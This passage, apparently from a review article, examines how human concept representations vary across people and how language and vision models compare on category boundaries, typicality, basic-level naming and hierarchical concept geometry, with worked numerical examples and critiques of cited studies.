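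A statistical program then sorted the people who shared a target into groups. It was set to favor fewer groups, but members of a group had to answer alike, apart from the inconsistency expected from the repeated questions. With about 100 people per target, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?", and the program found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

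Most participants were unaware of this variety. They expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

Marti and colleagues treat each group as a different version of the concept, which may go too far. Two people could know the same things about penguins but compare them by different properties, one by body shape and the other by habitat. They would then differ only in how they weight those properties, like the difference between Nosofsky's tasks. The study also repeated its questions within one session, so people may have remembered their answers. If so, the program underestimated how much each person's answers vary and found too many groups.

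People might share dimensions but weight them differently, which would reconcile this variety with the success of methods such as SPoSE. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the dimensions that Hebart's group found in the THINGS choices, concludes that people share a mental representation built from a small number of meaningful dimensions. But those dimensions came from the pooled choices of thousands of people, so they can't show that each person gives them the same importance. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) found evidence of both shared and individual patterns in judgments of faces. A model based on about 130 of a person's own judgments predicted that person's choices better than the consensus of the crowd did. But its advantage over a model without individual differences was only 0.02 to 0.04 in correlation, so most of what could be predicted about face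 judgments was common to everyone.

When people fall into distinct groups, their average ratings can match nobody's actual ratings. Suppose half of them judge by body shape and rate a penguin's similarity to a robin at 9 and to a seal at 1, while the other half judge by habitat and give the opposite ratings. Both averages are 5. A model that rates both pairs at 5 gets a perfect score, even though every person rated one pair as far more similar than the other.

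Majority votes can also produce a set of answers that no individual gave. If three people answer three questions, and each is in the minority on a different one, no one has given the majority answer to all three. A model that always predicts the majority could therefore reach the noise ceiling on THINGS while giving a combination of answers that no person gave.

Cultural differences make the choice of target even harder. Marti's participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers expect a more varied group to show more diversity. A model that distinguishes two kinds of blue, as Russian does, might score lower against English speakers' answers without being any less human-like. Even within one language, the right grouping can depend on the purpose. Botanists call a tomato a fruit, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that it was a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the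 law should follow everyday meaning.

### The same score for different mistakes

Two models can get the same score when compared with the same human judgments and still fail in different ways. In the following invented example, people and two models rank all ten pairs of five objects from most similar (1) to least similar (10).

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
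| dog–horse | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| car–bus | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| cat–horse | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| horse–car | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| horse–bus | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| dog–car | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| cat–car | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| dog–bus | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| cat–bus | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Spearman's correlation depends on the squared differences between the human and model ranks. These add up to 56 for each model, so both have a correlation of 1 − 6×56/(10×99) = 0.66 with the human ranking. Model A's errors are spread over the whole table, but it still ranks every pair of animals and the pair of vehicles above all the mixed pairs. Model B puts nine of the pairs in the same order as people do, but it ranks a car and a bus as the least similar pair, so it has no category of vehicles.

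Odd-one-out questions would distinguish these two models. Model A answers nine of the ten possible triplets as people do, and Model B answers seven. With more objects, however, an odd-one-out score can also fail to reveal a missing category. Suppose a category contains 50 of the 1,854 THINGS concepts, and a model's only failure is that it does not represent the members as similar. This can affect only triplets that include at least two of the 50, which make up about 0.2% of all triplets. The model would therefore lose at most about 0.2 percentage points, less than many of the differences between the fitted models above.

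Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same model, as Bollepally and colleagues found with figurative language. Reporting accuracy separately for each category would reveal a failure like Model B's, but not whether a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, the networks in Mahner's comparison may group oranges by colour and shape.

### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

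One improvement is to test a fitted model on kinds of things not used in the fitting. New photographs of the same kinds are not enough. Peterson's weights for fruit worked moderately well on new fruit but failed on animals, and Avitan and Golan tested on new images throughout and still often picked the wrong model. They recommend choosing images on which the candidate models disagree, since only those can help identify the best model. They also suggest limiting the adjustments made in fitting, for instance by using what is known about how people differ from one another. If matching a model to a person takes a much larger adjustment than matching one person to another, the model is probably organized differently from both people.

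Using several tasks also limits how much fitting can help. Nosofsky took the map from one task and predicted each of the others by estimating just three numbers. A vision or language model could be tested the same way, using one representation to account for similarity ratings, category learning and typicality with only a few adjustments for each task. Fitting a separate matrix to each task would remove that limit.

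Interventions can test why a model gives an answer. If a person and a network both pick a hammer as the odd one out from a set with two oranges, a researcher can replace the hammer with a basketball. A person who judges by kind will pick the basketball, but a network that relies on colour and roundness may pick an orange instead. Researchers can also suppress the direction inside a model that seems to represent fruit and check whether its choices change. If the choices stay the same, the model contained the information but did not use it for that judgment.

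## Category boundaries, typicality and basic-level names in language models

Since the 1970s psychologists have asked people which things belong to a category, which members are the best examples of it, and what they would call the thing in a picture. Researchers now use these answers to test language models. A model could group robins with penguins and still not represent the robin as the better example of a bird, so doing well on one test doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

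### Sorting a thousand words

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, combined two of Rosch's lists with one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Together the lists contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The researchers compared this data with the internal vectors of more than 40 language models. They left out commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude because outsiders can't read those models' vectors.

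They used two kinds of vector. A static embedding is the fixed vector that a model looks up for a word before it starts processing. A contextual embedding comes from a later layer, as the model processes the word in a sentence such as "This is a robin." To find a model's categories, they used k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to the average of its group, and they set that number to match the human categories. They measured agreement by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

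The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, while most recent models are decoders, which predict the next word from the words before it. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, also came close to the best layers of recent models. So a rough division into human-like categories doesn't seem to need a large or modern network. It also appears early in training. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, agreement rose from nearly zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and only slowly after that.

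The exact level of agreement is less certain. In the paper's appendix, static embeddings score much lower on the separate lists, at 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and at most 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The best-layer scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each layer by its agreement with the human categories. On the other hand, the lists contain some doubtful members, such as "bat" under birds and "bandaid" under clothing, so a model that separates bats from birds gets a lower score for a distinction most people would accept.

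### Typicality in the vectors

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the results with people's ratings. These are some of the correlations for static embeddings:

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
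| CLIP, text part | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Most decoders had correlations below 0.2. The 0.38 that the paper highlights for BERT comes from the shortest list, and BERT's correlations on the other two were lower. Using the layer that best separated the categories usually didn't help. BERT's three correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03.

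Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. But a weak correlation with human typicality ratings is not strong evidence that a representation is unlike a person's, because even the SPoSE vectors, which come entirely from people's choices, failed a similar test of typicality for animals.

### Do models compress more efficiently than people?

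The paper's most striking claim is that language models organize concepts more efficiently than people do. Grouping things saves effort, because someone who knows that an animal is a bird doesn't need a separate entry for every fact about it. But it also loses detail. Shani and colleagues express this trade-off as a cost:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's group provides about which item it is. For N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it is

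complexity = log₂N − (n₁·log₂n₁ + n₂·log₂n₂ + …) / N

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β sets the weight given to distortion. If every item has its own group, there is no distortion, but complexity is as high as possible. Putting everything in one group reduces complexity to zero but creates a lot of distortion. The combined score is low only when the items form a few compact groups.

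With β set to 1, the k-means groups from every model had a lower loss than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people accept "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and support flexible reasoning.

The comparison favours the models from the start, because distortion is measured in the model's own space. K-means chooses groups to minimise distortion in that space, whereas people formed their categories without knowing it. Suppose a model places four items, A, B, C and D, at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line. The k-means groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, with centres at 0.5 and 9.5. Every item lies 0.5 from its centre, so the distortion is 0.25. If people instead group A with C and B with D, the centres are 4.5 and 5.5, every item lies 4.5 away, and the distortion is 20.25. Both groupings have two groups of two, so both have a complexity of 2 −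 1 = 1 bit. The sum of complexity and distortion is therefore 1.25 for the k-means groups and 21.25 for the human ones.

But people may see A and C as nearly the same. If their mental space puts A at 0, C at 1, B at 9 and D at 10, the human grouping has a distortion of 0.25 in that space and the model's has 20.25. Each grouping therefore looks efficient when distortion is measured in the space that produced it.

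Complexity can't do much to favor the human categories either. Rosch's 1975 list has between 50 and 60 items in each of its ten categories, which gives a complexity of about 3.32 bits, nearly the maximum for ten groups. Ten k-means groups therefore can't be noticeably more complex, and they should have less distortion. This doesn't fully prove that the human categories had to do worse, since k-means doesn't always find the best grouping, and Shani and colleagues also tried other numbers of groups. But the result mostly shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's space, which was already clear from the imperfect agreement between the two groupings.

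The efficiency score also had no clear relation to how capable a model is. Across 13 models, it correlated at −0.20 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With so few models, that correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) makes a fairer comparison for emotions by placing people's and models' own responses in one common space. People and language models responded to the same scenarios, and the researchers described each emotion by the appraisals (judgments about the situation) that went with it. They compared the distance between emotions with the variation within each one. Every model separated emotions more sharply than people did. A program trained to tell two emotions apart relied on the equivalent of about 3 or 4 dimensions for the models and 9 for people. Disagreement among the human participants could explain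 part of this difference, but the result supports the narrower claim that models' emotion categories are more clear-cut than human ones.

This doesn't show that human categories are inefficient, because efficiency depends on what the categories are supposed to preserve. In earlier work on colour names, Zaslavsky and colleagues analysed human categories as a form of efficient compression. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) extends this approach to language models and argues that human-like categories can emerge in them through the same principle, although some leading models end up with simpler systems. In the standard version of this theory, a good category preserves information about something specific that matters to its users. Shani and colleagues had no such target for their word lists, so they used compactness in the embedding space instead.

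### Testing typicality through a model's words

Other researchers have measured typicality from a model's predictions or answers. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, gave early models such as BERT and GPT-2 sentences like "A robin is a bird" and measured the probability each model gave the last word. For 565 items from Rosch's 1975 study, these probabilities correlated with human typicality ratings at 0.24 to 0.41. A simple program that predicts each word from the four before it did about as well as several of the smaller neural networks, so some of the agreement came from common word sequences.

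Misra and colleagues' second test used the finding that people generalize more readily from typical examples. For instance, people are more likely to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. The researchers used invented words, so that the models couldn't already know the answer, and measured how probable "All birds can dax" became after "Robins can dax". Models tend to repeat any phrase they have just read, so the researchers also tested conclusions about the wrong category, such as fruit, and corrected for that tendency. The correlations with human typicality ranged from 0.27 to 0.45. The researchers concluded that text alone was not enough to learn typicality as people do.

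That conclusion now looks premature. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* (2023), Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate from 0 to 100 how typical a book was of a genre, based on a short description. They averaged 20 answers for each book and compared the result with the average of about ten human ratings. For the mystery genre, the correlation was 0.92 across 1,000 books, half of them mysteries. Part of that correlation comes from distinguishing mysteries from other books, which only requires finding the category boundary. Among the mysteries alone, the correlation was 0.76, still much higher than anything in Shani's results.

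GPT-4 also did well on tweets by members of the US Congress. Its ratings of how typical a tweet was of the Democratic Party correlated at 0.89 with people's ratings across all the tweets, and at 0.58 among Democrats' tweets alone. For the Republican Party, the correlations were 0.85 across all the tweets and 0.71 among Republicans' tweets alone. The tweets were written in 2023, and GPT-4's main training data ended in September 2021, so the model is very unlikely to have memorized them.

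In a working-paper version of the study, Le Mens and colleagues compared several methods on the same books. The table gives each method's correlation with human ratings for the mystery genre. In the rows marked "cosine", a book's rating is the similarity between its vector and a prototype of the genre.

| Method | All books | Mysteries only | Other books only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
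| GPT-3.5, asked | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3 (Curie), asked | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, cosine | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| BERT, cosine | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| BERT, trained further on 680,000 books | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Asking a model directly for typicality ratings does not always work, and the GPT-3 model's answers were useless. Cosine similarity can also work fairly well, as it did for ada-002. In the BERT rows, the extra training data contained only each book's genre labels, with no typicality ratings, yet the model's confidence in the label "mystery" then matched people's ratings fairly well, even among mysteries. A model that learns which books belong to a category can therefore also learn much about how typical each one is.

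More recent models also show some human-like structure in tests that use words. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) applied a test like Misra's to Italian words for everyday categories and their subtypes. It compared how well a model predicted a sentence about the example people named most readily with how well it predicted one about an example they rarely named. The models did better when the difference between the two examples was larger for people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category. In 92% of cases, at least one person in an older study of American undergraduates had given the same answer. The models generally agreed on a single favourite more than the students did, but not for occupations, where 33% of the students and 32% of the models chose "doctor".

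### Why answers and vectors can disagree

Shani's results differ from those for GPT-4 partly because the models and materials were different. Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4's internal vectors, and Le Mens and colleagues did not use Rosch's items. But even a single model can give different results under the two methods, because cosine similarity combines everything in a vector, including information unrelated to typicality.

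An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this can happen. The first number expresses how many typical bird features a thing has, and the second expresses something unrelated, such as how often the word appears in scientific writing. Let "bird" be (2, 4), "robin" (3, 1) and "penguin" (1, 3). The cosine similarity with "bird" is 0.71 for the robin and 0.99 for the penguin, so by this measure the penguin is the more typical bird. Yet the first number alone ranks them correctly, with 3 for the robin and 1 for the penguin. When someone asks about typicality, the later layers can use that number and ignore the other. Similarly, reweighting brought out the major divisions between animals that were already present in VGG.

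Static embeddings are also a poor fit for rare words, which models often split into pieces. RoBERTa, for example, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", neither of which means anything by itself. Shani and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces before the model had combined them. They report that the number of pieces does not explain their results, but the static vector still leaves out whatever the model computes later. Ningyu Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B definitions, and the activations they read from it placed most objects in the right category. That was an easier test than clustering without labels, but it suggests that Llama models contain much better category information than their static vectors show.

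Models' answers have the opposite weakness, since a model that rates robins as typical birds may only be repeating descriptions of people's views from its training text. Misra's test with invented properties is better in this respect because it requires the model to generalize rather than give a rating.

### Sparse features

If the problem is that a vector mixes many properties, separating them might help. Researchers try to do this by training a smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and can approximately reconstruct the activations from that list. People can often recognize what makes a number non-zero, such as a topic or a kind of object, so researchers treat these numbers as the model's features.

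Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated Shani's tests with such features in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They measured the similarity of two words by dividing the number of active features the words share by the number active for at least one of them. If "robin" has four active features, "bird" has three, and they share two, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. This measure resembles Tversky's contrast model.

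The features did no better than the original activations. In the main experiment, which used the very small model Gemma 3 270M, their best score for recovering human categories was slightly lower than the original activations' score. For most categories, their correlation with human typicality was close to zero. The features' rankings were closer to the model's own cosine similarities than to human typicality judgments.

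However, the method counts a feature as either active or inactive and ignores its strength. If a model represents the robin as a more typical bird by activating a "bird" feature more strongly, this measure can't detect it. The sets of features are also unstable. Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and checked which of the noun's features stayed active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so it should keep the features of "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Instead, some of the noun's original features disappeared. In artificial data built from known features, a large enough autoencoder behaved as expected. The failure on typicality may therefore be due as much to sparse autoencoders as to the model's concepts.

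### Naming things at the basic level

Rosch's experiments showed that people usually name things at the basic level, calling a beagle a dog, for example. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether models that take both images and text do the same. They showed 28,250 pictures, 50 for each of 565 categories, to Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo and asked for a description of the main subject "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's name.

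| Model | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 60% | 54% |
| Molmo (7B) | 52% | 49% |

Both models used the basic-level name slightly more often for living things than for other objects, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Sawyer and colleagues regard this as consistent with human behaviour, and they take any rate above 50% as a sign of a human-like preference. That threshold is weak support for the claim, because they did not sort the remaining answers into broader names, narrower names, synonyms and mistakes. If a model says "dog" 52% of the time, it has a strong preference if its other answers are synonyms, but hardly any if they are all "beagle". The preference was also visible only when the models were asked to be brief. Otherwise, they tended to write long descriptions that might use both "passenger plane" and "plane" for the same picture.

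For the expert prompt, the model first had to name the kind of expert who would study the object and say that it was one. Basic-level names fell by 6 points for Llama and 3 for Molmo, as Tanaka and Taylor's work with human experts would suggest. But this drop doesn't show that the models used more specific names instead. Answers were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models used some of these to introduce themselves as experts, so a few answers may have ended before naming the object. Counting how often "dog" became "beagle", and how often it became "animal" or nothing at all, would show whether the models shift to more specific names as human experts do.

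## Concept hierarchies: how networks learn them and where they are encoded

A beagle can be called a dog, a mammal or an animal, and these names form a hierarchy from specific to general. Ordinary language models don't receive such a hierarchy during training, so researchers have asked how a network could learn one, where a trained model encodes it, and whether it affects the model's behavior.

### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

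Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network takes an item such as "canary" as input, passes it through a hidden layer, and outputs a list of properties, such as whether the item can fly. It is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. After each example, the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The hidden layer changes the order in which the network learns, although it doesn't enable a linear network to compute anything new.

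A variant of their example has four items with three properties each. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The table shows how many properties each pair shares.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
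| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks such data into modes. Each mode is a pattern across the items, together with the properties that go with it. The animal–plant mode assigns +1 to animals and −1 to plants. Multiplying each entry in the canary's row of the table by the matching sign and adding the results gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The same calculation gives 3 for the salmon and −3 for the oak and the rose. These sums are three times the original values, so the mode's eigenvalue is 3. The pattern that assigns +1 to every item has an eigenvalue of 7, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have an eigenvalue of 1. A mode's singular value, s, is the square root of its eigenvalue.

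If the weights start out small, the network learns each mode along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is the strength of the mode in the network at time t, a₀ is its tiny initial strength, and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The strength rises from a₀ to s. With a₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Time to reach half strength |
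|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 7 | 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animal or plant | 3 | 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 1 | 3.45τ |

The network learns to separate animals from plants well before it separates canaries from salmon. Without a hidden layer, every mode would reach half strength at about the same time, so the stages come from the network's depth as well as the data. Young children also tend to make broad distinctions before fine ones. Shani and colleagues found that rough categories appear early in OLMo's training, which is at least consistent with the theory.

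Between stages, the network makes mistakes that are not in its training examples. When it has learned to distinguish animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon, its output for "the salmon flies" is 0.5, because half of the animals in the training data fly. The value later falls to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who say that worms have bones.

They also worked out when a network can learn a category at all. Suppose a category has Kₒ objects and K_f features, in a world of Nₒ objects and N_f features. Each of its features occurs in a member with probability p, and background features occur with a lower probability q. The category's coherence is

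C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

The network learns a category only if the category's coherence, C, is above 1. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects with 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 objects with 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, and the network can't distinguish it from noise.

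All this supports Rosch's idea that categories follow the structure of the world. When two of these networks start from small random weights and learn the same data, they end up with nearly the same table of similarities between items, even though their individual units differ. If they start from large random weights, they still give the same answers, but their tables differ. So even in this simple case, whether the tables agree depends on how the networks learn as well as on the data.

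The theory has important limits. For example, linear networks can't handle meanings that change with context. People also chose the properties, and a different choice can change the hierarchy. If we add two properties that only the canary and the rose share, and two that only the salmon and the oak share, the distinction between those two pairs has an eigenvalue of 5, so the network learns it before the distinction between animals and plants.

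The theory also doesn't easily explain why people learn basic-level names such as "dog" before broader ones such as "animal". With an ordinary hierarchy, it always gives the broadest categories the advantage. Saxe and colleagues could give the basic level, in the middle of the hierarchy, the advantage only by making its categories very different from one another, with negative similarities between them. They add that children learn names after they make their first broad distinctions, so the two findings may not conflict.

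### Categories as vectors in a language model

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, examined how a trained model represents a hierarchy at its final layer. At this layer, the model has one vector for the text so far and one for each word (strictly, each token) it could produce next. The larger the dot product of a word's vector with the text's vector, the more probable the word.

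Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by the effect of adding it to the vector for the text. Adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more probable without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird, or of English against French. To make this work, they first transform the word vectors by subtracting the average and rescaling the result so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. The ordinary dot product in this transformed space is what they call the causal inner product. Under it, concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, such as a text's language and the sex of the person it describes.

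They prove that a perfect "animal" vector, if one exists, has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. They also prove that subtracting a parent concept's vector from its child's gives a vector at right angles to the parent's. For example, if the word vectors are (1, 1) for "robin", (1, −1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "oak", the concept vectors are (1, 1) for bird, (1, −1) for mammal and (1, 0) for animal. The animal vector has a dot product of 1 with both "robin" and "dog" and 0 with "oak", so adding it to the text's vector favours both animals equally. Bird minus animal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to animal.

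A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a simplex, the simplest shape with one corner for each alternative. Three alternatives form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

This geometry fits a biologist's taxonomy better than Rosch's graded categories, because it represents a penguin as exactly as much a bird as a robin. Saxe and colleagues' theory does allow for typicality, since items can lie at different distances from the end of the bird–fish axis. Park and colleagues expect the dot products in a real model to vary somewhat, but they treat that variation as noise. Researchers could test whether it is noise by correlating it with people's typicality ratings.

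They tested the theory on Gemma 2B, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each noun category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and checked it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the average for held-out members fell to about 0. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

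Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. Individual reptile-mammal pairs varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to triple the odds between two particular words or cut them to a third. These changes can be calculated from the word vectors alone, regardless of the text, so they aren't separate evidence about how the model behaves.

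### Would random words do as well?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles and simplices arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. They report similar results from random controls and conclude that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

For simplices this is a strong objection. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and in a space with thousands of dimensions four random points almost never do. The objection applies less directly to the right angles. Two random vectors with 2,048 numbers each, as in Gemma 2B, are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. But Park and colleagues compared the parent with the child minus the parent, so the parent is part of both vectors. If parent and child were unrelated vectors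 of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71. Their control with randomly chosen parents gave values far from 0, as this predicts.

The more serious problem is that every bird word is also an animal word. Suppose four animal words have unrelated vectors, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and the first two are birds. If a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then animal is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and bird is (½, ½, 0, 0). Bird minus animal is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to animal. Overlapping word lists are therefore enough to produce the result, even if the vectors encode nothing about what the words mean.

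Park and colleagues knew of this problem, and shuffled vectors did give right angles in their first test. In a second test, they estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 for shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones. This answers the simplest form of the criticism, but the real vectors might give this result only because words in a category resemble one another, so that different samples have nearly the same average. Many lists of related words that aren't part of a taxonomy would also meet that condition.

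A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, a related post, doubted that words picked by ChatGPT are random enough to serve as controls, since its choices depend on how it generates text. Drawing tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary avoids this problem.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but trace it to how often words appear near one another. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". After correcting for how common each word is, they found that this association falls roughly exponentially with the distance between words in WordNet. Each extra step reduces it by about 70% in their fitted curve.

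They then applied much the same mathematics as in the canary example, but used word associations instead of shared properties. For a regular tree, they proved that the first main direction of the word vectors reflects depth in the tree, and the later ones separate the broadest branches first and then finer ones. The theory applies to word2vec, whose vectors come entirely from such co-occurrences. To test it, they drew small trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. The word vectors in both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predicted directions much better than shuffled vectors did.

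Nava and Wyart also ran Park's right-angle test on vectors they had built from the fitted curve, without using a language model. The difference between each child vector and its parent was again nearly at right angles to the parent. A model can therefore show this pattern without a special mechanism for hierarchies. But the proof doesn't cover how transformers learn, and the tests left out words with more than one sense in the chosen vocabulary.

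People mention "dog" and "mammal" together partly because they already classify dogs as mammals. If this explanation is right, a match with WordNet is no more independent of human writing than a match with human similarity judgments.

### Finding the parent in the child's vector

Park's method is limited to the final layer and to single-token concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied earlier layers and included multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth". They used hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the cases a model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

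For each level of each hierarchy, the researchers used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the child's vector at a middle layer to the parent's vector at a later one. Running the map backwards gives a direction for each possible parent. The method then assigns the child to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

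To test whether the model uses these directions, they changed its vectors while it was running. In a prompt about Paris, for example, they subtracted the "part of France" direction, added "part of Germany", and checked whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table gives the results for two of the five hierarchies, using only cases that all four models had answered correctly.

| Model | Places: right parent | Places: successful changes | Organisms: right parent | Organisms: successful changes |
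|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 63% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 55% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% | 55% | 80% | 12% |

Across the five hierarchies, accuracy ranged from 53% for research topics to 98% for organizations. Changing the model's answer was usually harder than reading the parent from its vectors. For research topics, attempts to change the answer succeeded only 12% to 19% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but the same directions rarely changed the model's answer. The model may use other information for that answer, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

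How often the changes work also depends on the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, changes to places worked 62% of the time in a multiple-choice prompt and 83% of the time in plain, unfinished sentences such as "Osaka is part of". A low score in one format therefore doesn't prove that the model never uses the direction.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then put it under fish instead of mammals. The model had passed the multiple-choice test on the cases used, so the mistake probably lies in the linear map and not in what the model had learned. The method also assigned the Chinese city of Leping to India and, at the next level, to Eastern Asia, which doesn't include India. Each level has its own map, so the answers at different levels can contradict each other.

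The relevant information takes up a small part of the models' vectors. The maps did best on accuracy and successful changes combined when they used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. These dimensions differ between hierarchies. A map fitted to one hierarchy often still found the right parents in another, but changes based on it mostly failed there.

Even so, Sakata and colleagues argue that different hierarchies have a similar shape inside a model. They compared sets of vectors by how the points cluster and form loops, which doesn't require matching individual items. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary texts. Some of that difference could come from processing, because the hierarchy vectors were averages that had gone through the fitted maps, while the noun vectors came straight from the model.

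### Comparisons with human records of knowledge

*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared vectors for 20,000 common English words from 21 language models with vectors computed from the links in Wikidata, a public database of facts that connects entities by many kinds of relation. The study used 80% of the words to fit a rotation and a change of scale that aligned the two sets of vectors, then checked whether each remaining word landed near its counterpart. For OpenAI's ada-002, the counterpart was among the 50 nearest of 4,000 candidates for over 60% of these words, compared with 1.25% by chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

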